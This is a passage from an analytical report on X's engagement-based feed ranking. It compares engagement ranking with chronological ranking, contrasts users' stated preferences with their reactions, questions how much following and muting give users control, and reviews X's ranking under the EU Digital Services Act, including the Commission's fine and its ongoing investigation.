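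None of the experiments on X tested the simplest case, in which the user's own list stays fixed. Researchers could show participants only posts from accounts they follow, with half the participants seeing them in time order and the other half in order of predicted engagement. Any difference between the groups would then come from the order alone.

### Predicted reactions and stated preferences

Ranking posts by predicted reactions is a good proxy for what a user wants only if she reacts most to the posts she values most. Otherwise the software is biased, in the sense used in economic models of delegation. The case for using reactions is that they are plentiful and hard to fake, while few users answer surveys about posts. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's internal tests also showed that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological order.

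But when Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in the study, the engagement-based feed scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed. For political tweets, it scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. A person may argue with an insulting post and still wish it had not appeared.

The researchers then took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and simulated a feed of the ten that the person most wanted to see. This is a fixed-list comparison, although nobody used the resulting feed. The simulated feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-based feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

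Following people's stated wishes could therefore make a feed more pleasant and more one-sided. A small change to how the rule broke ties avoided much of this problem. Ties were common because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke them in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so it is weak evidence of what the same rule would do with 1,500 candidates.

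Other studies find a similar gap between what people react to and what they want to see. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to express, and software reranked their posts to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished content that attracts engagement from content that an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged feeds as a whole, considering the balance of perspectives, which a program cannot do if it scores each post separately.

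Platforms might lose little by changing their ranking rule. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant drop in likes, reposts or time spent on X when they moved hostile posts down. But their experiment lasted a week and included a few hundred people, so it could easily have missed a small loss, and a small loss matters to a company that sells advertising.

### Whether following and muting keep users in control

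One defence of ranked feeds is that users control them. They choose whom to follow, and X removes posts from muted and blocked accounts before scoring the rest. Narayanan pointed out that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, so a user could improve her feed by taking time to mark posts as "not interested". Research on YouTube supports part of this defence. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to studies done after people had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

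Muting, though, only removes posts, and it works only on accounts and subjects the user already knows she dislikes. When she mutes a stranger, the next post in the ranking replaces the muted one, and there are hundreds of millions of others. Muting also can't bring back any of the 570 posts she missed from accounts she follows.

The accounts a person follows do not fully determine what appears in their feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the accounts in people's engagement-based Twitter feeds with the political mix of the accounts they followed. Right-leaning accounts appeared more often than that mix would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often. The difference could come from how Twitter ranked posts from followed accounts, from the posts it added from other accounts, or from both.

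The *Nature* study found that ranking affects whom people follow. When participants moved from time order to For You, the time-ordered feed they would have seen at the end had a share of posts by conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than that of people who had stayed on time order. These participants still chose to follow the accounts, just as they might follow one that a friend recommended. But a user's list is partly a record of what the software showed her earlier, so it is weak evidence that she, rather than the software, controls the feed.

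People also need to notice a problem before they can correct it, and most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants did not notice a large change in ranking. Better controls might help, but adding more settings is not enough. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and software built a feed from their answers. They preferred that feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Among participants who filled in structured settings by hand, 33% preferred their own feed and 28% preferred the baseline.

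### Ranking under the EU's Digital Services Act

As Bekavac and Mayer explain, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

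A platform's description of its ranking can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. The platform might tell users that it ranks posts by predicted likes and replies, but whether the holiday photo or the insult ranks higher depends on how much each reaction counts. In another example, from Bekavac and Mayer, the 2025 code contains extra routes for finding "evergreen" posts and videos, but not the criteria for what counts as evergreen. These routes are all off by default, but if X has turned them on, they would plausibly be among the main parameters that Article 27 requires it to disclose.

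The obvious way to comply with Article 38 is to offer a time-ordered feed of followed accounts, which relies on the user's own list and leaves the ranker no discretion. But Article 38 only requires platforms to offer the option, and 76% of the participants in the *Nature* study were using For You, X's default, when they joined the study. The study also suggests that the option has less effect for people who switch to it late, because the accounts they found through the ranked feed remain on their list.

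In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over its advertising repository, researchers' access to data and the misleading design of its blue checkmark. It has not penalised X under the DSA for its ranking. X challenged the fine in the EU's courts on 16 February 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026).

The fine came out of proceedings that the Commission opened in December 2023. The part that deals with ranking is still open, and the Commission extended it on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X has properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*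 lists possible infringements under Articles 34, 35 and 42, but none under Articles 27 or 38.

Platforms have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing every moderation rule would help people evade the rules, and that companies treat their weights as trade secrets. Under Article 40, approved researchers can still request data that the public cannot see. With X's real weights and one user's predicted reactions to candidate posts, a researcher could rank those posts under several sets of weights and count how many of the top 30 change.
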